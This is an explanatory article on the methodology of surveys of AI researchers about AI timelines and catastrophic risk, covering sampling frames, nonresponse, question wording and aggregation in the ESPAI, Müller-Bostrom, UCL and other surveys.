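# Methodological criticism of surveys of AI researchers on timelines and risk

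## How AI researchers are surveyed and where a survey can go wrong

Surveys of AI researchers collect their views on when machines might match or outdo human beings, and how much good or harm might follow. They date back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence and got a median answer of fifty years. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list last updated in January 2024, has twenty surveys on that question.

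The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Most of the public argument concerns two figures from that round. The first is the respondents' combined forecast of a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is their median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

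Other results from the same questionnaire make both figures harder to interpret. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116.

The two headline figures are influential because most journalists and officials cannot judge the technology themselves, and a number from thousands of people in the field seems the best substitute. A VentureBeat headline reported the even chance of AI beating humans at all tasks. TIME's 2024 profile *Katja Grace* credited her with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers think. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, lists the 2047 date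 among its key findings. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her defence of the method, Grace argues that the survey also matters because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and it is evidence against that.

### From a list of names to a single figure

A survey begins with a sampling frame, the list of people from which researchers choose whom to invite. The frame for the 2023 ESPAI was everyone who had published in 2022 in the journal JMLR or at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI). Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the messages bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered.

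To get even that many responses, the team sent an announcement, an invitation and at least four reminders, all within three weeks of October 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about risk would have little to react to. The team also tested payment by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes.

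Each respondent saw only some of the questions, which the survey software assigned at random. The HLMI date is based on 1,714 answers and the date for all occupations on 774, while each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine learning paper, drew around 250 estimates. Random assignment keeps each smaller group a fair sample of all respondents. It also makes it possible to test whether wording affects the answers, by asking different people the same question in different words. For example, half of the respondents got every question about dates in a "fixed-years" form (how likely is this within 10, 20 or 50 years?), and the other half got a "fixed-probabilities" form (in how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%?).

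Either form yields three pairs of a year and a probability from each person. To turn these into one date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Call the curve of respondent *i* F*ᵢ*(*t*): that person's probability that HLMI will have arrived by year *t*. The group's curve is the plain average,

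F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F*ₙ*(*t*)] / *n*,

and the headline year is the *t* at which F(*t*) reaches 0.5. So 2047 is not the year that the middle respondent named. It is the year by which the probabilities average one half, and they can do so without anyone holding that view: three people who give 95%, 40% and 15% also average 50%.

Every respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The 5% figure is the median probability they gave to the extremely bad outcome, and the mean was 9%.

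### Where error gets in

Survey methodologists use the term "total survey error" for everything that can make a result inaccurate, and they sort these errors by the stage where they arise.

Coverage error arises when the sampling frame omits people the survey is meant to describe. For example, an engineer who helped build a leading model in 2022 but published nothing at the six venues was not invited to the 2023 ESPAI.

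Sampling error arises because the people picked from a list may happen to differ from the rest. In 2022 the ESPAI team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and another random half would have given slightly different numbers. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of this error, which shrinks as the number of answers grows. The band of uncertainty around the HLMI curve narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues point out that this came from the larger sample, not from any convergence among the forecasts. A larger sample reduces only this error, so a survey of 4,000 people with a poor sampling frame or a lopsided response can mislead more than a careful survey of 300.

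Nonresponse error arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. About 85% of the researchers the ESPAI team could reach in 2023 did not respond. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the survey's median estimate of a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment is too high.

Measurement error is the gap between what people think and what they write down. In the 2023 ESPAI, people given the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people given the fixed-years form put it 34 years away. The survey assigned the forms at random, so a gap that wide must come mainly from the form itself. The published date of 2047 combines the two. A smaller flaw is that the fixed-years form of this question had a longest horizon of 40 years, while the other fixed-years questions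 had 50. The team kept this mistake from an earlier round so that the rounds would stay comparable.

Processing error arises when researchers clean and code the answers and calculate results from them. Grace and colleagues had to decide what to do with a respondent who wrote "never" (they entered 100,000,000 years), one who wrote "2033" where the question asked for a number of years (they entered 10), and people who gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date, which is impossible. Their filters for faulty and incomplete answers removed up to 1,356 of 17,793 answers about dates, just under 8%. The "never" rule has little effect because the team averaged probabilities rather than years. An answer of 100,000,000 would dominate an average of years, but it adds roughly nothing to the average probability for any given year. The team also found that the exact ceiling on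 years made no difference.

The choice of summary matters more. In December 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the answers about dates in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and advised against quoting only the year with a 50% probability. His preferred short summary, which pools the questions about tasks and occupations, is that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. This is much harder to quote than 2047, but it more fairly reflects how unsure the respondents were.

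These errors are hard to separate by comparing different surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard that asked attendees at a talk on existential risk a question adapted from the ESPAI about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers' median answer to the original question was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%. Self-selection is an obvious explanation for the difference, but the Harvard organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later. Random assignment within a single survey gives much better evidence about any one source of error.

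### Opinion and forecast

People use such results to support both a claim about opinion, that AI researchers give HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, and a claim about the future, that HLMI really has that chance. A flaw in a survey can invalidate one claim without affecting the other.

Nonresponse makes a survey misrepresent the field's opinion if the people who answer are not typical of the field. Their forecast might still be accurate, since respondents could be better informed than those who did not reply. A survey in which every AI researcher answered honestly would establish what the field believes, but its forecast could still be wrong by decades. Measurement error threatens both the measure of opinion and the forecast. If the same person would say 17 years or 34 depending on the form of the questionnaire, the forecast is unreliable, and it is also unclear what that person believes.

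Grace and colleagues are cautious about the forecasts they collected. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that answers that differ so widely cannot mostly be close to the truth. In defence of the group figure, they note that the average of many noisy guesses is sometimes fairly accurate. This works only to the extent that people's errors differ and cancel out, so averaging does not correct for a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares.

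Grace of AI Impacts defends such surveys by arguing that policy rests on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken ones of whoever is deciding. She adds that the numbers are rough estimates, and that more analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact figures. A rival team at University College London (UCL) defends its own survey similarly. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, it says expert answers are valuable for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power.

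How accurate a survey needs to be depends on how its results are used. Suppose the true median for extremely bad outcomes were 2%, the figure Zhang and colleagues got from machine learning authors in 2019, rather than 5%. The claim that nobody in the field takes the danger seriously would still be false. But anyone who had set a budget for preventing a catastrophe by multiplying its cost by 5% would have to cut that budget by more than half.

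### The main surveys, 2012 to 2026

The years below in which human-level AI reaches a 50% chance come from AI Impacts' list, unless another source is named.

- 2012–13: Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), polled four groups, 170 people in all. The groups' medians ran from 2040 to 2050.
- 2016: the first ESPAI, with 352 authors from two machine learning conferences. 2061.
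- 2017: Walsh questioned 200 AI experts (2061), 101 robotics experts (2065) and 548 non-experts (2039).
- 2018: Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 164 people from three AI conferences. 2074.
- 2019: Zhang and colleagues, 524 conference authors, of whom 296 gave usable dates. 2059.
- 2022: the second ESPAI, with 738 respondents. 2060. In the same year Michael and colleagues asked 327 computational linguists whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had experts and proven forecasters debate such risks and put numbers on them.
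- 2023: the third ESPAI, with 2,778 respondents. 2047.
- 2024: the UCL survey, with 4,260 respondents, on attitudes and worries. Also the fourth ESPAI.
- 2025: the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, its median member expects AI to rank by 2040 as a "technology of the century".
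- 2026: Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

Some of the dates refer to different events. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a lower bar than ESPAI's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the ESPAI result.

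AI Impacts appears not to have published the 2024 results of the fourth ESPAI by early December 2026, although the FAQ it posted on 31 October 2025 said they were "coming soon". The newest ESPAI figures therefore date from October 2023. The UCL answers are from the summer of 2024, and Tech Brew (2025) was already warning readers that they came before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

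### Who the critics are

Much of the criticism comes from AI researchers. Two of them, Thomas Dietterich and Tim van Erven, appear as critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to the wording of the extinction question. The article also discusses the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the threats to humanity's existence. The movement's critics say that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Bloggers have also examined the numbers, including thezvi, whose *AI Impacts Survey* reviews the 2023 results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Adamczewski's work is more a re-analysis of the data than a criticism of it.

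Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the ESPAI, which raises a natural worry about bias. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Her point about incentives is fair, though she has the most at stake.

The UCL team are the critics closest to professional social research. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who work in a department of science and technology studies, argue that surveys built around predictions hide the uncertainty and variety in what researchers think. Their own survey let people describe their main worry in their own words. Grace has criticised that survey because its response rate was 4%, the team selected the population itself without making the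 choice transparent, and it apparently left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

None of these critics is known mainly as a survey methodologist, and neither is anyone on the ESPAI team. The team's 2023 paper has nine authors, of whom one belongs to a psychology department, one belongs to a computer science department, and seven work at AI Impacts or independently.

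## Who counts as an expert: samples from 2012 to 2025

AI experts have no official register, as doctors do, so every survey team decides who counts as an expert when it builds its own list. Teams have selected people by conference attendance, citation counts, publication at chosen venues, membership of a professional association, and papers posted online. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey best shows how much this choice can matter, because they gave the same questionnaire to four different groups.

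### Four lists, one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent out their questions between November 2012 and May 2013. They describe the four groups in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many were sceptical of claims about easy progress.
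- AGI: people at two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had organised one and hosted the other. Most of this group did technical work, but they were also committed to the view that the field should return to building general intelligence.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
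- TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older and more senior than the average academic.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
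| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, so it had a large influence on the pooled results. The pooled median year, 2040, is the same as the AGI group's median, which was the earliest of the four. The pooled figure for superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, was 75%, but the AGI group said 90% and the other groups said between 50% and 60%.

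Pooling changed the risk figures even more. The abstract reports about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome, but the EETN and TOP100 groups put it at about one in five. For existential catastrophe alone, the pooled mean was 18%, more than twice the figure for either of those groups. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would reduce the 18% to about 12%, but that still would not be correct, because the four lists together do not represent any population of interest.

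Müller and Bostrom themselves published all the group figures and pointed out the gap between the theoretical and technical groups. Some of their other choices are harder to see in the results. They counted anyone in two groups once in each. They also left "never" answers out of the averages, and 28 people ticked "never" for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. The median of 2075 for that question therefore covers only people who thought the probability would get that high.

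### A refusal and three late replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* attacked the field's ambitions, had given a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference. He refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided.

Dreyfus's complaint had some basis. Two of the four main questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and someone who thinks the idea is confused has no sensible answer to them. The invitation to the TOP100 group also said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have put off people who disliked the premise. But the letter urged people to respond even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided". The form had a "never" box for every date, and nearly 18% of respondents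 ticked an option saying that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI. So some people with views like Dreyfus's took part, but nobody knows how many others refused as he did.

Müller and Bostrom checked whether non-respondents' forecasts differed from respondents'. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The one from PT-AI put a 50% chance of HLMI 55 years later than that group's median, and the two from TOP100 put it on average 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the sample was too small for a confident judgement, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

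The three replies show that not everyone who ignored the survey was a sceptic, but they cannot show much more. If 70% of all non-respondents expected HLMI later than their group's median, three replies drawn at random would still include two or more early dates about 22% of the time, so the result is compatible with a strong lean towards scepticism. The three were also not a random draw, because 25 of the 28 people contacted did not answer. People who answer a personal email may well resemble the original respondents more than they resemble Dreyfus. Müller and Bostrom could not follow up with the EETN members, 90% of whom had not replied, because the invitation had gone to a mailing list.

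### Anyone who has posted a paper

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL used a much broader definition of an AI researcher. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. The papers came from the site's categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. Their 165,226 authors include scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In June 2024 the team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors from this group. It sent two reminders and offered no payment.

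About 7,600 people started the UCL questionnaire, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. These counts give response rates of 7.6%, 5.3% and 4.3%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, following a standard definition that includes people who only started. AI Impacts criticises the survey using a rate of 4%, which matches the number analysed. Comparing that 4% with the 15% for the 2023 ESPAI is a little unfair, because the 15% includes people who answered only part of the questionnaire. Among people with working addresses, 18% opened the ESPAI and 14% finished it, both still more than twice the corresponding UCL rates.

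Grace's other criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ vary in strength:

- The excluded questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they dropped 1,058 completed questionnaires from people who had not clicked "yes" on the consent form. That is a rule about research ethics and has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, though it is odd that so many people finished a survey without consenting to it, and the team does not explain why.
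- The choice of population. Grace called it opaque in October 2025, when the team had already released its results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The paper of March 2026 describes the sampling frame well enough for someone else to rebuild it, so this objection no longer holds.
- Nonresponse bias. This criticism still stands. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably likelier to answer, but they do not compare respondents with non-respondents, as the ESPAI team did.

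The UCL team calls its method "purposive, convenience sampling", terms for samples chosen because they suit the purpose or are easy to reach. Such samples do not support precise claims about a wider population. The label is surprisingly modest, given that the team emailed a random selection of authors. It also fits badly with the paper's abstract, which states that only 3% of "AI researchers" prioritise existential risks.

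### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

That 3% comes from an open question, which respondents answer in their own words. The ESPAI questions about extinction are closed, meaning that they name an outcome and ask for its probability. Researchers can use open questions to learn what is uppermost in people's minds, but need closed ones to learn what people think of a topic the researcher raises.

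The UCL team received 3,718 answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and loss of jobs (7.1%). Roughly 125 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

Ananya Karanam, a team member, reported this on the website of Responsible AI UK, which had funded the project. The headline was a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, followed by "Our survey suggests not." That does not follow from the result, because someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of causing mass unemployment could easily name unemployment as their main worry. The survey question allowed only one answer, so it cannot show how many respondents would rank extinction second or third,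 or how likely they think it is.

The share of answers about existential risk also depends on how they were categorized. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. One answer they filed under disempowerment was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what ESPAI's extinction questions describe. Together with existential risk, these three categories total 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, the largest single category. That total is an upper limit, because some of the answers surely concern lesser problems and some may be counted twice. But the team did combine four related categories when it reported that nearly 25% of answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

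The two surveys agree more than the dispute between their authors suggests. The 2023 ESPAI also had a closed question in which 1,345 people rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. AI Impacts itself says that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. So it is quite possible that most researchers give a disaster at least a 5% chance but very few think of it first.

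That list of scenarios also let respondents rate misinformation, inequality, bias and authoritarian control, and 115 of them added a concern of their own. The UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, write that ESPAI's approach "doesn't allow for alternative framings of risk or concern", but this is fair only for the extinction questions taken alone.

### Nine samples compared

Other teams have drawn the line around "AI researchers" in other places. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe a survey from 2019 of everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Michael and colleagues surveyed people who publish at computational linguistics conferences for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech.)

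*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) has the most mixed sample. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field wrote mainly to NeurIPS authors but added about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was attending. He asked people how much they agreed with various statements instead of asking for probabilities.

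O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other surveys. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its members, the Pew Research Center surveyed people it classed as AI experts, and Bao and colleagues (2025) wrote to corresponding authors on papers listed in Web of Science, a citation database.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Replies | Risk question and result |
|---|---|---|---|
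| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two sets of conference attendees, a Greek association, the 100 most-cited authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | Probability of existential catastrophe: mean 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2018 authors at two conferences | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Probability of an extremely bad outcome: median 2% |
| *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 of 6,323 (5%) | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? 36% agreed |
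| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | Probability of an extremely bad outcome: median 5%, mean 9% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of papers on arXiv | 4,260 analysed of 99,516 (4.3%) | Greatest worry, in own words: 3.4% existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | NeurIPS authors, students, contacts, safety fellows | 111 of about 1,090 (10%) | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated": 43% agreed |
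| AAAI, 2025 | Members of the association | 475 | 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI |
| Pew, 2025 | People classed as AI experts | 1,013 | How positive people felt about AI's effects on society: experts were more optimistic than the public |
| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | Corresponding authors in Web of Science | 2,352 (8%) | 41% saw both high risks and high benefits |

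The results in the last column measure different things, so the table cannot show which group worries most. For example, the 36% of computational linguists who thought a catastrophe plausible could each have put its probability at 1% or at 50%.

### Who is missing

Leaving out people who do not publish matters more for AI than for most sciences, because companies build the leading systems and keep much of the work private. O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly because researchers outside universities use it, yet 77% of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations. They warn that as companies come to dominate the field, secrecy could make researchers' views harder to learn.

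It is unclear how including the missing lab employees would change the results. Industry researchers who answered the 2023 ESPAI gave the same 5% median as academics, but they had all recently published at a major venue. Colleagues who work on unreleased models may know things that would raise or lower their own estimates.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the ESPAI list also leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who have published only at those conferences would not be invited, though they have probably thought more about AI's effects on society than most people who train image classifiers. Mitchell was invited but ignored the email, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suspects that senior people with full inboxes are generally more likely to do the same.

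The effect of seniority on who responds differs between surveys. Among the authors Zhang and colleagues contacted, respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it) than non-respondents, and more often worked in academia. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by contrast, Michael and colleagues think that senior researchers were probably over-represented, along with academics and people in the United States. They add that their personal networks may have influenced who answered.

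Other disciplines are largely absent from the machine learning surveys. Whether machines will be able to do every job depends mainly on technology, but whether the result is good or bad for humanity also depends on economics, politics and law. Economists, historians of technology and specialists in international security are sampled only if they have published at a machine learning venue. The UCL sampling frame includes some social scientists who study AI. This broadens coverage but makes the label "AI researcher" less precise. About 5% of the respondents said their job involved AI only slightly, and 32 people said it did not involve AI at all.

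### Experts in what?

Even a perfect list of people who build AI could include many who are poor at predicting its progress, and Grace and colleagues add that their respondents may know little about the non-technical factors that affect it. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, and only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts uses the 7.6% as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It is good evidence of that, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely.

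The XPT allows a rough comparison between kinds of expertise. In 2022 its organisers asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, was 0.38%.

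The superforecasters were not necessarily right. They earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one has a track record of predicting extinctions. The group of AI experts was also small, and its confidence interval ran from 0.49% to 10%. But the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight, so a survey that selects only for knowledge of AI leaves out another relevant kind of expertise, skill at forecasting.

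Knowledge of AI risk is a separate kind of expertise. Field found that 63% of his respondents had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This basic concept in AI safety is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

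Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, but it is equally plausible that people who already worry about AI choose to read that literature. The 2023 ESPAI has the same problem. Respondents who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. Because the survey collected all its data at one time, it cannot show whether thinking about these impacts raised respondents' estimates or whether they were worried first.

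O'Donovan and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty of deciding who counts as an expert by asking researchers about their own concerns, which each researcher knows best. But someone who needs a forecast cannot use a list of main worries instead.

### Whether the list changes the answer

Coverage error distorts a result only if the missing people would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues could partly test this in 2023, when they expanded from two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, to six. Authors from the two original venues and those who published only at the four new ones differed by about three months in their date for a 50% chance of HLMI. On nearly all the narrower tasks, the gap was about half a year or less, although it reached four and a half years for beating professional testers at all Atari games. The dates for automating all occupations, which ESPAI calls full automation of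 labor (FAOL), were about six years apart, a small gap for an event that respondents placed 93 years away. According to AI Impacts, answers about existential risk hardly changed either.

Seniority made little difference to the risk answers. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59% among those with more than 1,000 citations and 48% among those who had spent over twenty years in their field.

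Where respondents had studied mattered more. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, against 5% for people educated in Europe or North America. Zhang and colleagues had also found shorter timelines among researchers educated in Asia. A sampling frame with more Asian-educated researchers would probably produce earlier timelines and a higher risk estimate.

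The ESPAI comparison eases concern about the choice of machine learning venues, but it provides little evidence about people outside them. All six venues publish similar work, and more than 500 people in the sample had published at both an old venue and a new one. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 ESPAI, which also sampled authors at top AI venues and so does not fill that gap.

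Surveys that sample from the same conferences can still get different answers. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, which both surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors. It was 2% when Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding, requiring machines to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker, but that alone seems unlikely to more than halve the estimated risk. A difference of three percentage points between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that they sampled different kinds of people.

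The list matters much more when people are on it because of their views on the question. Someone who attends a conference on artificial general intelligence probably already thinks it is achievable, and the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. When Field's survey asked for agreement on a five-point scale that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. The sample included few safety researchers, though, so removing them would raise the overall average only from 3.13 to about 3.3.

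The audience poll at Harvard is a more extreme example. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between academics and other attendees at a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The decision to attend seems to have mattered much more than profession. Publishing at NeurIPS doesn't require an interest in AI risk, so the ESPAI list is unlikely to have this problem. But the sample can still be skewed if opinions about risk affect who replies.

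## Who did not answer the 2022 and 2023 surveys

In October 2023 the ESPAI team had working addresses for 18,459 researchers, of whom 15,681 answered no questions. The response rate was 15%, compared with 17% in 2022, when 738 people answered. The team invited everyone on the 2023 list rather than a random sample, so any difference between the views of the 2,778 respondents and those of the whole list would come from nonrespondents thinking differently. The completed questionnaires alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

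### Where the survey lost people

Most of the people who did not answer the 2023 survey never opened the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened it, so more than 15,000 of those emailed did not. Another 492 opened it but answered nothing. Of the 2,778 who answered at least one question, 2,650 (95%) finished. The completion rate was much lower in 2022, when 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished.

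So most people who did not respond can only have reacted to the emails or to what they already knew. The emails were vaguely worded and did not mention risk, but they showed some of the team's names and affiliations (AI Impacts, Oxford and Bonn) and linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted a lot of press.

Katja Grace doubts that many recipients worked out from this that questions about extinction were coming. In the AI Impacts FAQ she points out that the abstract of the 2016 paper, one of the linked documents, deals only with timelines. In 2022 she also sent small batches of invitations under different logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. The logos made no clear difference, and each combination had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. This is weak evidence, because she was changing other parts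 of the invitation at the same time and says it was not a careful experiment. The 2016 round is better evidence, because it produced the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes with a somewhat higher response rate, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

People who opened the 2023 questionnaire could look at three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts concludes that there was little room for bias at this stage. That is probably right, but relatively few missing answers could lower the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome, which was 5%. Of those who responded, 57.8% gave a probability of at least 5%. If all 492 people who left would have given less than that, adding them back would reduce the share to 49%, and the median would fall below 5%. It is implausible that all 492 left because they thought the risk was low,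 since people abandon questionnaires mostly because they are busy or bored. Still, 492 people would be enough to lower the median this way, and thirty times as many never opened the questionnaire.

The response rate is ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Michael Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys and estimated about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Their 2024 preprint also cites a survey of life scientists with a 15.7% response rate. Hamilton's paper is an old guide for industry, and a survey with an ordinary response rate may have a large nonresponse bias or none.

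### The critics' case

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher and former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he declined the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought that many of them, as in previous years, came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but thought that overall the team should have asked for a careful analysis of each risk instead of how much to worry. He doubted that most respondents were doing such analysis, and the team did not ask them to justify their numbers.

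Part of this is a complaint about wording, which would apply even if everyone had answered. But Dietterich's refusal is also evidence about nonresponse, because he is a senior researcher who declined to take part over an opinion closely related to the one the survey measures. His remark about previous years suggests that he already knew the series, in which case a vague invitation could not have hidden the subject from him. Hubert Dreyfus had turned down Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire a decade earlier for much the same reason.

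Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" and included no mechanism for it. Someone who feels that way after one round is unlikely to answer the next, so a repeated survey could gradually lose sceptical respondents.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could say why they were not taking part, but only twelve people used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent effects they expected from such research: one did not want to help campaigns to slow AI down, and the other thought long-term risks were taking attention away from "systemic problems". Grace suggests that people like this might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely, and says the effect on the results would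 be small.

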